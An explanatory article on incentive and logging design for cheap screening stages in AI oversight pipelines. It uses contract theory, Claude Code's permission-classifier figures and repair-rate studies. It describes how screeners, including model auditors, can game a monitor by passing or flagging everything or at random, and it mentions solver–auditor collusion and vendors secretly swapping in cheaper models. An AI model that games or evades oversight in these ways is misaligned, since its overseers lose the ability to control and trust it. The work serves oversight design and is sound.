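# Incentives for cheap screening stages in multi-stage AI oversight pipelines

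## What a screening stage does and why it may be done carelessly

A multi-stage oversight pipeline checks an AI system's outputs in stages, each more expensive than the last. A cheap check screens every output and sends some to an expensive check, while the rest go through without further review. Organisations build these pipelines because the checks they trust most, such as expert review or long reasoning by a strong model, cost too much to run on every output.

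A multi-stage oversight pipeline has four roles. The producer is the AI system under oversight. The screener, a person or a model, is the cheap first stage, which either flags an output for the reviewer or passes it. The reviewer is the expensive second stage and gives a verdict on each flagged output. The designer sets the rules and pays or trains the screener. A faulty output that the screener passes is called a miss. Misses are the pipeline's weak point because the reviewer never sees them, and usually nobody learns whether the screener studied the output or passed it without checking.

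### A permission check for a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screening stage in use. Claude Code is a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on a user's machine. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. Auto mode uses a classifier instead. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and outputs a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the filter blocks an action. The same model then reads the same material with a different final instruction and reasons at length before deciding. The filter takes little compute because it writes only one token.

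Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the acceptable actions, and the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, the filter missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%, so the reasoning step let through about one in nine of the bad actions that the filter had caught. With only 52 cases, 6.6% is three or four actions, and the true rates could be considerably higher or lower.

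A one-token filter with fixed weights can't put less effort into checking an action, because its developers set how much computation it does on each one, but the person it replaced easily could. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so the hope of a reward for catching the command could not have kept them alert.

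This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which may have made them laxer than a working developer. The set-up is a less likely explanation for the drop in the share of dangerous commands they blocked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Someone who can recognise a destructive command at the tenth prompt can still recognise it at the sixtieth, so unless the people with long sessions were a different sort of tester, skill cannot explain the drop, and they were presumably paying less attention.

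### Who the screener can be

The most familiar screeners are employees, whose effort is the time and attention they put in. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) gives the examples of a junior analyst who screens projects for an investment committee, a compliance officer who flags transactions for legal review, and a claims adjuster whose recommendation goes to a supervisor.

A designer can also hire an outside vendor to run a screening model. The vendor's effort is then mostly computing power, and the customer cannot see how much of it the vendor uses. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, point out that providers gain by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer wants, and they cite earlier work which concluded that a customer can hardly detect the switch from the responses alone. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*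 (2026) extends this concern to monthly subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access, where the relationship has no fixed end. In the contracts that Saig and colleagues propose, the customer runs both a coarse check and, where it seems worthwhile, a costly one afterward. A designer who buys screening leaves the coarse check to the vendor, so any computing power the vendor secretly saves directly affects what the reviewer sees.

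Finally, the screener can be the designer's own model while it is still in training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train a solver that produces an answer together with an auditor that chooses whether to escalate the answer to a fuller procedure such as a debate. The designer wants the auditor's verdict to depend on the answer it is checking, but cannot confirm this from a log, despite owning the weights and being able to count every token of the auditor's reasoning. The count measures only length, and a model can write a long paragraph about a piece of code and still reach a verdict that does not depend on the code.

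### The hidden-action problem

The standard economic model of this kind of delegated work is called hidden action, or moral hazard. A principal (here the designer) gives an agent (here the screener) a task that takes effort. More effort makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it, since a careful screener sometimes misses a fault and a careless one sometimes finds it by chance. The principal observes results but not effort, so any reward has to depend on results.

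Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this down compactly for AI agents. The agent picks an action *e* at cost *c*(*e*), the action determines the probability of each outcome *o*, and the contract promises a payment *b*(*o*) for each outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payment minus cost,

E[*b*(*o*) | *e*] − *c*(*e*).

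Now suppose the payment is the same whatever the outcome. Every action then has the same expected payment, so the agent chooses the one with the lowest cost. This is enough to explain careless screening, without assuming that the agent is malicious or incompetent.

The classic treatment is Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). If the principal could observe the agent's action, a contract that penalised every action but the right one would achieve what Holmstrom calls the first-best solution. When the principal observes only the payoff, they can reach only a second-best solution, which Holmstrom proves is strictly worse under his assumptions. One of these is that the agent dislikes risk. Pay that depends on results exposes the agent to luck, so the principal has to weigh this burden against the extra effort that such pay induces.

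The problem arises only when the two parties' interests diverge and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does, according to *Contract theory* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), a popular account of Holmstrom's work. If the principal can see the action, pay can depend on the action rather than on results. If the interests coincide, a fixed salary is fine. So an employee who cares about faults for their own sake may screen carefully on flat pay, and no doubt many do. How far people in general respond to pay is an empirical question. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) reports that output per worker rose by 44% when a car-glass company moved from fixed pay to pay per piece. It attributes about half of the increase to the same workers doing more and half to the company attracting more productive ones. That is a large effect, but it comes from work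 whose output is easy to count, unlike careful screening.

### The running example

Suppose the producer makes 10,000 outputs a day and 2% of them (the base rate, π), or 200, are faulty. A review costs $10 an item and is always right, which is a simplification because the real reasoning step above was not. A fault that gets through costs $1,000. Careful screening costs the screener $0.10 an item in effort. It flags 90% of the faulty outputs (the hit rate, *h*) and 5% of the sound ones (the false-flag rate, *a*). The filter in Claude Code has similar rates, about 93% and 8.5%.

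With careful screening, the reviewer receives 180 faulty outputs and 490 sound ones, 670 in all, at a cost of $6,700. The screener's effort costs $1,000. Twenty faults slip through and do $20,000 of damage. The total is $27,700 a day, or $2.77 an item, which is also what the general expression for the cost per item gives:

0.10 + 10 × [π*h* + (1 − π)*a*] + 1,000 × π(1 − *h*) = 0.10 + 0.67 + 2.00.

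The screener also has options that take no effort. It can pass everything. It can flag everything, which leaves the designer in the same position as having no screener. Or it can flag outputs at random, say 6.7% of them, so that the reviewer receives 670 items a day, the same number a careful screener would send.

| What the screener does | Reviews | Misses | Effort | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
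| Passes everything | 0 | 200 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Flags 6.7% at random | 670 | about 187 | $0 | $193,300 |
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Screens carefully | 670 | 20 | $1,000 | $27,700 |

Every effortless strategy flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, so *h* equals *a*. With effort, the screener here flags 90% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, and all of the screener's value to the designer comes from that difference. Random flagging at a rate *q* costs the designer $20 − $10*q* an item, which is never less than the $10 cost of reviewing everything.

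Careful screening therefore saves the designer $72,300 a day compared with the best arrangement without it, and costs the screener $1,000 in effort. But flat pay gives the screener no financial incentive to be careful. If the designer pays a fee *F* for the day, a careful screener keeps *F* − $1,000, while a screener who passes everything, flags everything or tosses a coin keeps *F*. Raising the fee doesn't change the $1,000 difference.

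Partial carelessness can also do harm. If a screener examines a share *s* of the outputs carefully and passes the rest unread, the daily cost is $27,700*s* + $200,000(1 − *s*). At *s* = ½ this is $113,850, which is more than the $100,000 cost of reviewing all 10,000 outputs, because each output passed unread carries an expected loss of $20 and a review costs only $10. If the screener examines less than about 58% of the outputs carefully, the designer would do better to abolish the screening stage and review everything.

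An old remedy is what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls a franchise contract, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and takes the whole result, good or bad. In screening, the designer would pay a fixed sum and the screener would bear every review fee and every loss. The screener would then face the costs in the table as its own and would choose to be careful. But a single miss would cost it $1,000, as much as a full day's effort, and an ordinary day brings twenty misses. Few employees could bear such losses, and a model has no money to lose. The remedy also requires that someone discover the misses, so that the screener can be charged for them. In practice, then, the designer has to use smaller payments tied to whatever evidence the pipeline yields, and has to calculate how large they must be.

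### Hidden effort and hidden reasons

So far, only the screener's effort has been hidden. What it found may be hidden too. The log shows the same pass whether the screener never examined a faulty output, examined it with full care and missed the fault (as happens with one fault in ten in the example), or found the fault and passed the output anyway.

A screener may have reasons to withhold what it found. An employee may want to spare a busy reviewer or a friend whose work is in question. A vendor may have learnt that customers complain about false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that the solver and auditor collude. A screener may also flag an output it believes to be sound because it expects no blame for asking for a second opinion.

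Economic theory separates the effort spent on investigating from the use made of the findings. Ye does this by assuming that the analyst has no separate reporting stage and that whatever the investigation turns up goes into the report. *Hidden Action or Hidden Information?* (Iossa and Martimort, 2013) combines both problems in one model, in which an agent gathers information and privately learns either everything or nothing about the conditions of production. The separation matters for design because a measure that reduces laziness may do nothing to reduce dishonest routing, and can make it worse. A bonus for each fault the reviewer confirms gives a screener a reason to look. If flagging carries no penalty, the screener has an equally good reason to flag everything and collect the bonuses without looking.

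### What "incentive" means for a model

Pay and temptation apply directly to an employee or a vendor, but the terms need translating for a model under training. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. By this definition, a model can be incentivized without thinking about rewards or wanting them. In the same sense, a model has an incentive to save effort only to the extent that training penalizes effort, for instance through a penalty on long reasoning, or that a careless habit is easier to learn than a careful one.

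The example shows how such a signal can go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose that the designer rewards the model for each correct decision, meaning a flag on a faulty output or a pass on a sound one. At the rates above, careful screening is correct on 94.9% of outputs, while passing everything is correct on 98%. Training on that reward would push the model toward passing everything, even if careful reading took no extra compute. An incentive in this sense also works only during training. Once the designer freezes the weights, a penalty for a miss doesn't change the model's behaviour until the next round of training, whereas an employee can respond to a new pay scheme the day it takes effect.

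## Choosing the record on which the screener is judged

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes contracts that attach payments to observed outcomes. Under such a contract, the designer of a screening stage can reward only what is on record when payment is due. The designer has some control over this record because they decide what the pipeline stores. It may contain the screener's decision, the final decision after review, the truth about the output, or some combination of these.

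Ye works out which combination to reward. In Ye's model, an analyst files a first report on a yes-or-no question, a chain of reviewers keeps or reverses it, and the organisation pays the analyst based on whatever record remains at the end. That record always includes the final report. It may also include the first report, the truth, both or neither, which gives four cases.

| | First report not on file | First report on file |
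|---|---|---|
| Truth not on file | The final report alone reveals nothing about effort | Process evaluation: reward agreement between first and final report |
| Truth on file | Outcome evaluation: reward a correct final report | Direct audit: reward a correct first report |

"Not on file" includes records that exist but that the organisation cannot use for pay, for example because someone paraphrased the original report or the law forbids it. Ye proves that no record gives a stronger incentive than a direct audit, and that adding the later history to the audit gains nothing. If the organisation has neither the truth nor the first report, it sees only a final "yes" or "no", which is equally likely after careful and careless work if both answers are equally common. Organisations often have only one of the two, and then they have to choose between paying for good outcomes and paying for agreement.

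### Final outcome or agreement

Let α be the probability that the first report is right, and suppose effort raises α by Δ. Ye describes the whole review process with two probabilities: *S*, that a correct first report still stands at the end, and *R*, that review repairs a wrong one.

The final report can be correct because the first report was right and survived, or because it was wrong and review repaired it. The probability of a correct final report is therefore

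α*S* + (1 − α)*R*.

The first and final reports can agree because a correct report survived, or because a wrong one did. The probability of agreement is

α*S* + (1 − α)(1 − *R*).

When effort raises α by Δ, the first expression rises by Δ(*S* − *R*) and the second by Δ(*S* + *R* − 1). These increases are the incentive strengths of the two records. The analyst will make the effort if the bonus times the incentive strength is at least the cost of the effort, so the smallest bonus that works is that cost divided by the incentive strength.

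*S* enters both formulas in the same way, so the records differ only in when they reward a wrong first report. The analyst gets an undeserved outcome bonus if review repairs the error and an undeserved agreement bonus if it doesn't. Subtracting the strength of the outcome incentive from that of the agreement incentive leaves Δ(2*R* − 1). As long as both strengths are positive, agreement is the better basis for pay when *R* is at least one half.

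Suppose that effort costs $0.10 a report and raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, so that Δ is 0.3. With a strong review process, where *S* is 0.95 and *R* is 0.8, the outcome bonus has to be 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.15), or $2.22, and the agreement bonus 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.75), or $0.44. A hard-working analyst would earn either bonus most of the time, so the expected cost per report is $2.08 for outcomes and $0.39 for agreement. A direct audit would cost $0.30. If the organisation cannot pay more than $1 for any single report, outcome pay cannot induce effort.

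Suppose the reviewers approve every report without checking it, so that *S* is 1 and *R* is 0. The final report is then the same as the first report, and a bonus of $0.33 on correct outcomes is enough. No agreement bonus works, because agreement is certain whatever the analyst does.

More rounds of review widen the gap. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), which studies models that repeatedly revise their own answers, writes accuracy after each round as (*S* − *R*) times the previous accuracy, plus *R*. Each round therefore multiplies the influence of the first answer by *S* − *R*. If a second round had the same rates as the strong review above, the required outcome bonus would rise from $2.22 to $14.81, while the agreement bonus would fall to $0.39. The effect is smaller in Ye's numerical example because each reviewer is only modestly informed. The chance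 of repair in that example is 31% after one reviewer and 53% after three, and agreement replaces outcomes as the better record at the third reviewer. Effort makes the first report ten percentage points more accurate, but makes the final report after ten reviewers less than one point more accurate.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, showed that a principal who intervenes in a project weakens the link between the agent's initial effort and the project's outcome. Ye adds that the same intervention can strengthen a different record, provided someone kept the first report.

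Ye's paper is a preliminary draft and contains no data. Readers can check the formulas above with a few lines of algebra, but whether the formulas apply depends on their assumptions and on the values of *S* and *R* in real pipelines.

### Measured repair rates

In most of the available measurements for language models, *R* is below one half. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, then had each of three reviewers accept or reject every answer. After a rejection, the first model revised its answer once. Its initial answers were right on 52 problems. With a mid-sized reviewer from another model family, all 52 stayed right and 12 of the 48 wrong answers became right, so *S* was 1 and *R* was 0.25. When the model reviewed its own work, *S* was 0.94 and *R* was 0.19. A weak reviewer that could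 solve almost none of the problems rejected two answers, and neither rejection changed whether the answer was right, which makes this reviewer a rubber stamp in Ye's sense. In all three cases, outcomes would have been the better basis for pay.

This was a pilot on one set of problems. The mid-sized reviewer's repair rate may be an underestimate because Tanveer could not parse 16% of its reviews and counted them as acceptances.

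The problems also had numerical answers, so a revision could replace one wrong answer with another. This happened 12 times with the mid-sized reviewer. As a result, only half of the wrong answers were left unchanged, and the incentive strength of agreement was 0.5Δ instead of the 0.25Δ that Ye's formula gives. Outcomes still gave a stronger incentive, at 0.75Δ. In general, if *C* is the chance that review changes a wrong answer at all, agreement is the better basis when *R* + *C* is at least 1. For a yes-or-no report, *C* equals *R* and the threshold is one half again. The general condition is needed when the first stage assigns a severity grade or writes a diagnosis.

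Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the same two probabilities for eleven models that reconsidered their own answers. Across three benchmarks, a model repaired more than half of its wrong answers in only one of 33 cases. These models are now well out of date, so their repair rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The large effect of changing the instructions is of more lasting interest. When a small Llama model was simply given a set of yes-or-no questions again, it kept 86% of its right answers and repaired 30% of its wrong ones. When the prompt told it to look for errors, it kept 55% and repaired 62%.

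In Ye's formulas, that prompt change lowers the strength of outcome pay from 0.56Δ to −0.08Δ, while the strength of agreement pay stays at about 0.16Δ. The negative value means that the final answer was more likely to be correct when the first answer was wrong, so a bonus for correct outcomes would have rewarded carelessness in the first answer. A designer who rewrites the reviewer's instructions may therefore reverse the screener's incentives without changing its pay, and should measure *S* and *R* again after each rewrite.

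### Where screening departs from the model

Ye assumes that both answers to the question are equally likely and that every report goes through review. Neither assumption holds in a screening pipeline. In the running example, only 2% of outputs are faulty, and the reviewer sees only what the screener flags.

Selective review makes *R* depend on what the screener does, whereas Ye's derivation requires *R* to be the same after careful and careless work. The reviewer in the example is always right, so it reverses every false flag, but it never sees misses and can't repair them. A careful screener makes 510 wrong decisions a day, 490 false flags and 20 misses, so review repairs 96% of them. A screener that passes everything makes 200 wrong decisions a day, all of them misses, so review repairs none.

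A designer who overlooked this and measured a careful screener would find *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.96, and would then follow Ye's rule and pay for agreement. That would be a mistake, because nobody reviews a pass. The first and final decisions on a passed output therefore always agree, and the screener could collect every bonus by passing everything. The table gives the results for the four strategies of the running example under each possible record.

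| What the screener does | Final decision correct | First and final decisions agree | Screener's decision correct | Flags confirmed / overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 98.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 0 / 0 |
| Flags 6.7% at random | 98.1% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 13 / 657 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 200 / 9,800 |
| Screens carefully | 99.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 180 / 490 |

The careful screener does not rank first on any of the three percentages. Even a direct audit fails if the designer reduces it to a single accuracy rate, because that rate favours passing everything here, as it did when used as a training reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a further problem with accuracy pay, which is that it becomes increasingly expensive as errors become rarer. Only the last column, which separates confirmed flags from overturned ones, distinguishes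 careful work from all three effortless strategies.

Ye reaches a similar conclusion for questions on which one answer is more common. The organisation should then measure how much more likely effort makes each combination of first and final report, instead of pooling all agreements. It should pay only for combinations that effort makes more likely, starting with those that provide the most incentive per dollar. Compared with random flagging, careful screening raises confirmed flags from 13 to 180, lowers overturned flags from 657 to 490 and leaves passes at 9,330. A confirmed flag is therefore evidence of effort, but a pass by itself is not. The organisation also has to record overturned flags so that it can detect a screener that flags everything.

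Even with a full log of flags, the designer may be unable to tell a careless screener from a careful one checking a better producer. Suppose the screener reads half of the outputs carefully and flags one in twenty of the rest at random. The reviewer then confirms 95 flags and overturns 490. A fully careful screener would produce almost the same figures, 95 and 495, if the producer improved until only about 1.06% of its outputs were faulty. But the half-careful screener misses 105 faults a day, compared with about 11 for the careful one. The designer needs some information about the passed outputs to tell the two apart, so Agarwal and colleagues also send a random share of those outputs to the judge.

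The reviewer's verdict is only a proxy for the truth. A reviewer that can see the screener's flags and tends to defer to them will confirm them whether or not the screener read the outputs. The last column of the table would then be as uninformative as agreement is under rubber-stamping.

### When the log omits routing or hides errors

Some pipelines store only one decision per output, because the reviewer's verdict overwrites the screener's flag or the database has a single "approved" field. If the designer later learns the truth and compares it with this final decision, they are in the outcome-evaluation cell of Ye's table. This is worse for screening than for Ye's analyst, because the reviewer corrects every false flag before the final decision, so false flags don't appear in the record. A screener that flags everything gets a perfect score, while a careful one scores 99.8% despite making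 more effort. A bonus for correct final decisions would therefore encourage the screener to send everything to the reviewer, and the screening stage would save nothing.

With a single screener, the total number of reviews would expose this, since 10,000 a day is hard to overlook. The total is less useful when several screeners feed the same queue and the log doesn't record who flagged what. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) studies this kind of problem, using data packets crossing a network as one example. The network's owner sees whether a packet arrived but not how much effort the agent at each link made, and can pay each agent only on the joint result. The agents are then playing a game with one another, because the value of one agent's effort depends on what the others do. A designer can avoid that game simply by storing the screener's identity and decision with each output.

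Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses "masking" to mean that later correction hides an earlier stage's weakness. In the paper's worked example, an agent gets 66.7% of its tasks right and a corrector catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are correct. Dividing the corrected rate by the raw rate gives a masking index of 1.35, so the agent looks 35% better than it is. In Ye's notation, this corrector has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.7. With these values, outcome pay keeps 30% of the effect of effort, while agreement pay keeps 70%.

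Azevedo's evidence comes mainly from simulations that share the theory's assumptions and use agents that do not adapt to being corrected. In one simulation, a rule that relied only on corrected results gave the agent 36% too much authority. An effect of that size may not carry over to real pipelines, but masking itself follows from arithmetic. In the running example, the careful screener's index is 99.8 / 94.9, or 1.05. A screener that flags everything has an index of 100 / 2, or 50, because its own decisions are right 2% of the time and the final decisions are always right.

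The reviewer doesn't catch the screener's misses, and a later stage can hide them too. Suppose that automatic tests after release catch 70% of the missed faults and that engineers fix them without recording where they came from. Only 6 of the careful screener's 20 misses then remain visible, compared with 60 of the 200 misses by a screener that passes everything. The difference shrinks from 180 to 54, so a payment based on surviving faults would have to be more than three times as large to motivate the same care. The tests are still worth running, but the designer needs to record each fault before anyone repairs it.

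### What to log

A designer can build a usable record in the following order.

1. Store the screener's decision on every output, with the screener's identity and the time, in a field that later stages cannot overwrite. This makes it possible to attribute misses and false flags to the screener. The decision should be final before any news about the result arrives. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model a chain of political overseers who decide whether to investigate and whether to keep or fire the person below them. If the overseers learn whether the policy succeeded before they decide, none of them investigates, because each can choose the decision that best protects their own job without finding out anything more. Their overseers face dismissal rather than bonuses, but a screener who has already seen a failed test or a user's complaint can likewise decide without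 reading the output.

2. Store the reviewer's verdict on each flag separately from the final decision. The designer can then count confirmed and overturned flags and pay differently for each. It also helps to record whether the reviewer knew about the flag. Occasionally hiding this from the reviewer shows whether confirmations depend on the output or on the flag.

3. Link every fault that comes to light later to the screener's original decision, and do so before anyone fixes it. For these outputs the designer has the equivalent of a direct audit. They are not a fair sample, because faults that cause visible damage are the likeliest to surface. A low number of complaints may mean that the screener is careful or that its misses are hard to notice. Verdicts on randomly chosen passes do not have this bias.

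4. Keep other traces of effort, such as reading time, notes, confidence scores and the amount of computation. Ye assumes that effort affects the record only through the accuracy of the first report, and warns that an organisation with such traces must add them to the model. They can make the record more informative than the formulas suggest. A pass two seconds after a reviewer opened a long document is good evidence that nobody read it. Paying for time or computation is riskier, since a screener can supply both without paying attention, so these traces are better used to choose which decisions to check.

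5. Build a validation sample of outputs whose truth the designer knows, and run it through the whole pipeline. Ye proposes this as a way to estimate *S* and *R* without modelling the reviewers. In a screening pipeline, the designer should estimate the repair rate separately for misses and for false flags, because a single average changes with the screener's behaviour. The sample also yields the hit rate and the false-flag rate. To learn how much of that accuracy comes from effort, the designer has to vary the effort, for instance by running a model screener with full and with reduced computation, or by giving human screeners more time on some batches than on others. That comparison, together with the cost of the extra effort, supplies what the designer needs to calculate a bonus.

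## Setting the bonus for a catch and the charge for a false flag

A designer who has a log of every flag and the reviewer's verdict on each one needs both to pay the screener a bonus *b* for each confirmed flag and to charge it for each overturned one, in the right proportion. With only the bonus, a screener in the running example earns more by flagging everything than by reading carefully. Faults make up 2% of the outputs, so a screener that flags everything earns 0.02*b* an item without reading anything. A careful screener catches 90% of the faults and earns 0.018*b* an item, less the $0.10 that its effort costs. Raising the bonus widens the gap. If there were only a charge for overturned flags, the screener could avoid it by passing everything.

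### The smallest pair that works

Let *b* be the bonus for a confirmed flag and *f* the charge for an overturned one, and let a pass earn nothing. The right amounts follow from comparing careful work with its two simplest alternatives. A careful screener expects to earn π*hb* − (1 − π)*af* − *c* an item, where *c* is the cost of its effort. Passing everything earns zero, so careful work is at least as good if

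π*hb* − (1 − π)*af* ≥ *c*.

Flagging everything earns π*b* − (1 − π)*f*. Careful work is at least as good as that if

(1 − π)(1 − *a*)*f* − π(1 − *h*)*b* ≥ *c*.

The left side of this inequality is what the screener gains by not flagging everything. The screener avoids the charge on the 95% of sound outputs that it passes and gives up the bonus on the 10% of faults that it misses.

A larger charge means that the bonus has to be larger for care to beat passing everything, and a larger bonus means that the charge has to be larger for care to beat flagging everything. The smallest values of both are therefore the ones at which careful work exactly ties with each alternative:

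*B* = *c* / (π(*h* − *a*)) and *f* = *c* / ((1 − π)(*h* − *a*)).

In the example, *B* is 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.85), or $5.88, and *f* is 0.10 / (0.98 × 0.85), or $0.12.

Both formulas contain the term *c* / (*h* − *a*), about $0.118, which is both the expected gain and the expected loss from flagging an output without reading it. Such a flag has a 2% chance of earning $5.88 and a 98% chance of losing $0.12, so it breaks even on average. Flagging after reading is profitable on average, because a careful screener flags 90% of faulty outputs and only 5% of sound ones. The shared term has to be large enough that this advantage of 85 percentage points makes up for the effort of reading. Dividing it by π gives the bonus, which is large because only one output in fifty is faulty, and which has to grow as faults become rarer. Dividing it by 1 − π gives the charge, which can be small because a flag on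 almost any output would incur it.

The table shows the screener's daily payment minus the cost of its effort under three schemes: a bonus alone, the bonus and charge together, and a version in which no payment falls below zero.

| What the screener does | $5.88 bonus alone | $5.88 bonus, $0.12 charge | No payment below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Flags 6.7% at random | $79 | $0 | $1,200 |
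| Flags everything | $1,176 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Screens carefully | $59 | $0 | $1,200 |

With the smallest pair, all four strategies give the screener the same expected payoff, so a real scheme needs a margin. If the designer raises both payments by 10%, to $6.47 and $0.13, a careful screener keeps $100 a day and one that makes no effort still earns nothing on average. The margin also discourages partial effort, because a screener that reads half of the outputs and flags or passes the rest unread keeps only $50 a day.

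Agarwal and colleagues reward their auditor in a similar way. It gains *r*<sub>catch</sub> for catching a bad answer, and pays *r*<sub>fp</sub> for a false positive and *r*<sub>audit</sub> for any audit. If an answer is sound with probability *p*, the expected gain from auditing it is

*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub> − *p*(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>).

With *p* at 0.98, no audit cost, and rewards of $5.88 and $0.12, this expression equals zero, so the bet is again fair. But their auditor bears the cost when it escalates an answer, while the screener in the example bears it when it reads one. Their expression therefore gives the right ratio of bonus to charge but not the size of either, since doubling both would still give zero.

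### When the screener has nothing to lose

The $0.12 charge requires a screener that can pay it, but contract theorists usually assume limited liability. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) defines limited liability as the condition that payments go only from the principal to the agent.

The designer can meet this condition by adding $0.12 to the payment for every output. A pass then earns $0.12, a confirmed catch earns $6.00 and an overturned flag earns nothing. The differences between the payments stay the same, so the screener has the same incentive to work carefully. As long as the designer settles each output separately, no cheaper scheme has the same effect, because an overturned flag has to earn at least $0.12 less than a pass and can't earn less than zero.

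A careful screener now collects about $1,120 for its 9,330 passes and $1,080 for its 180 catches, or $2,200 a day. Its effort costs $1,000. The other $1,200 is rent, the amount a screener earns above the cost of its effort because its effort is hidden. The designer has to leave the screener this much because it could earn the same amount by passing everything. It could also earn $1,200 by flagging everything and collecting 200 bonuses of $6.00.

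The rent more than doubles the price of screening but is small next to the pipeline's other costs. Reviews, misses and the screener's pay now come to $28,900 a day, compared with $100,000 for reviewing every output. The rent is also the most the designer should spend on observing effort directly, for example by auditing a vendor's computing logs. In an example from Ezra and colleagues, a principal who sees only the result has to pay 0.50 for a success to get the best action. If the principal always inspects that action, at a cost of 0.10, a payment of 0.35 is enough. Inspection removes a rent of 0.15 and leaves the principal 0.05 better off. In the running example, inspection would be worthwhile at any cost below $1,200 a day, provided it showed whether the screener had been careful.

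The designer can eliminate most of the rent by settling accounts once a day instead of item by item, deducting the day's charges from the day's bonuses and paying nothing if the balance is negative. A careful screener earns bonuses of about $1,059 and incurs charges of about $59, so its balance is almost never negative. A screener that flags everything has an expected balance of zero, but it still gains because it keeps any positive balance and its losses are forgiven. If faults occur independently, its balance typically varies by about $84 a day, and the forgiven losses are worth about $34. Raising both the bonus and the charge by 3.5% cancels that advantage, and the designer pays about $1,035 a day instead of $2,200.

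This estimate depends on a steady base rate. If half of all days had 100 faults and half had 300, flagging everything would earn the screener about $600 on the 300-fault days and nothing on the others. The screener would average $300 a day just because the producer happened to make more faults on some days.

### Bonds and deferred pay

Daily settlement works because the screener's earned but unpaid bonuses serve as security for its charges. A bond provides the same security in advance. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying officials enough that they would lose more from dismissal than they would gain from a bribe, and recovering the extra cost through an entrance fee.

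In the example, the screener would deposit $1,200 each morning, enough to cover the charges even if the reviewer overturned 10,000 flags. In the evening it would get back the deposit minus $59 in charges, plus $1,059 in bonuses. The designer still hands over $2,200, but $1,200 of that was the screener's own money, so the screener no longer earns a rent.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines why employers rarely ask workers for bonds. Lack of cash doesn't fully explain this, because most workers have some savings and employers don't ask for those either. An employer may be tempted to accuse an honest worker and keep the bond. Giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't remove the temptation, since the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to demand harder work or lower pay. Courts in England and America refuse to enforce agreed damages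 that exceed the actual loss. People also resent punishments that seem out of proportion, and a demand for a bond signals distrust. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this resentment matters most.

Some of these objections are weak for a screener. A $0.12 charge is hardly disproportionate for a false flag that costs the designer $10 to review. The employer's temptation to cheat is more serious, because the designer usually controls the reviewer. Each real catch that the reviewer wrongly overturned would save the designer the $5.88 bonus and bring in the $0.12 charge. A vendor asked for a deposit would have good reason to insist on the right to see the verdicts and dispute them.

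Deferred pay needs no deposit. The designer holds back part of the screener's earnings and pays them at the end of the contract, unless the screener turns out to have been careless. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, asked whether this could replace a bond. In their model, per unit of time, shirking is worth *v* to a worker and leads to dismissal with probability *p*. Workers will make the effort only if they would lose at least *v*/*p* by being dismissed. A bond of that size is at risk from the start, but deferred pay takes time to build up, so a new worker on ordinary total pay has nothing to lose and shirks.

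In Akerlof and Katz's main case, the employer does better to add a premium of *v*/*p* to the worker's total earnings and pay everything at the end. The worker then has enough at stake to deter shirking on every day of the job. Akerlof and Katz show that the cost per unit of effective work falls as the premium rises towards *v*/*p*, because a larger premium shortens the initial period of shirking.

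The employer pays this premium once but pays the rent in the item-by-item scheme every day. If a careless day saves the screener $1,000 and the designer would notice it half the time, the screener needs to have $2,000 at risk. Over a 250-day contract, the premium comes to $8 a day, compared with $1,200 a day for item-by-item settlement. However, Akerlof and Katz assume that the employer never dismisses an honest worker and always pays what it owes. They also assume that the worker can wait to be paid. A crowdworker who has bills to pay cannot go unpaid for a year, and would be unwise to trust a client who proposed it.

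They mention two ways to avoid the premium. An employer can start new workers on tasks that are easy to monitor, which for a screener would be outputs the reviewer is going to check anyway. The premium is also unnecessary if dismissal carries enough stigma, because the worker then already has something to lose. A vendor with many customers may be in this position, but only if those customers would hear about its carelessness.

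### A reviewer that makes mistakes

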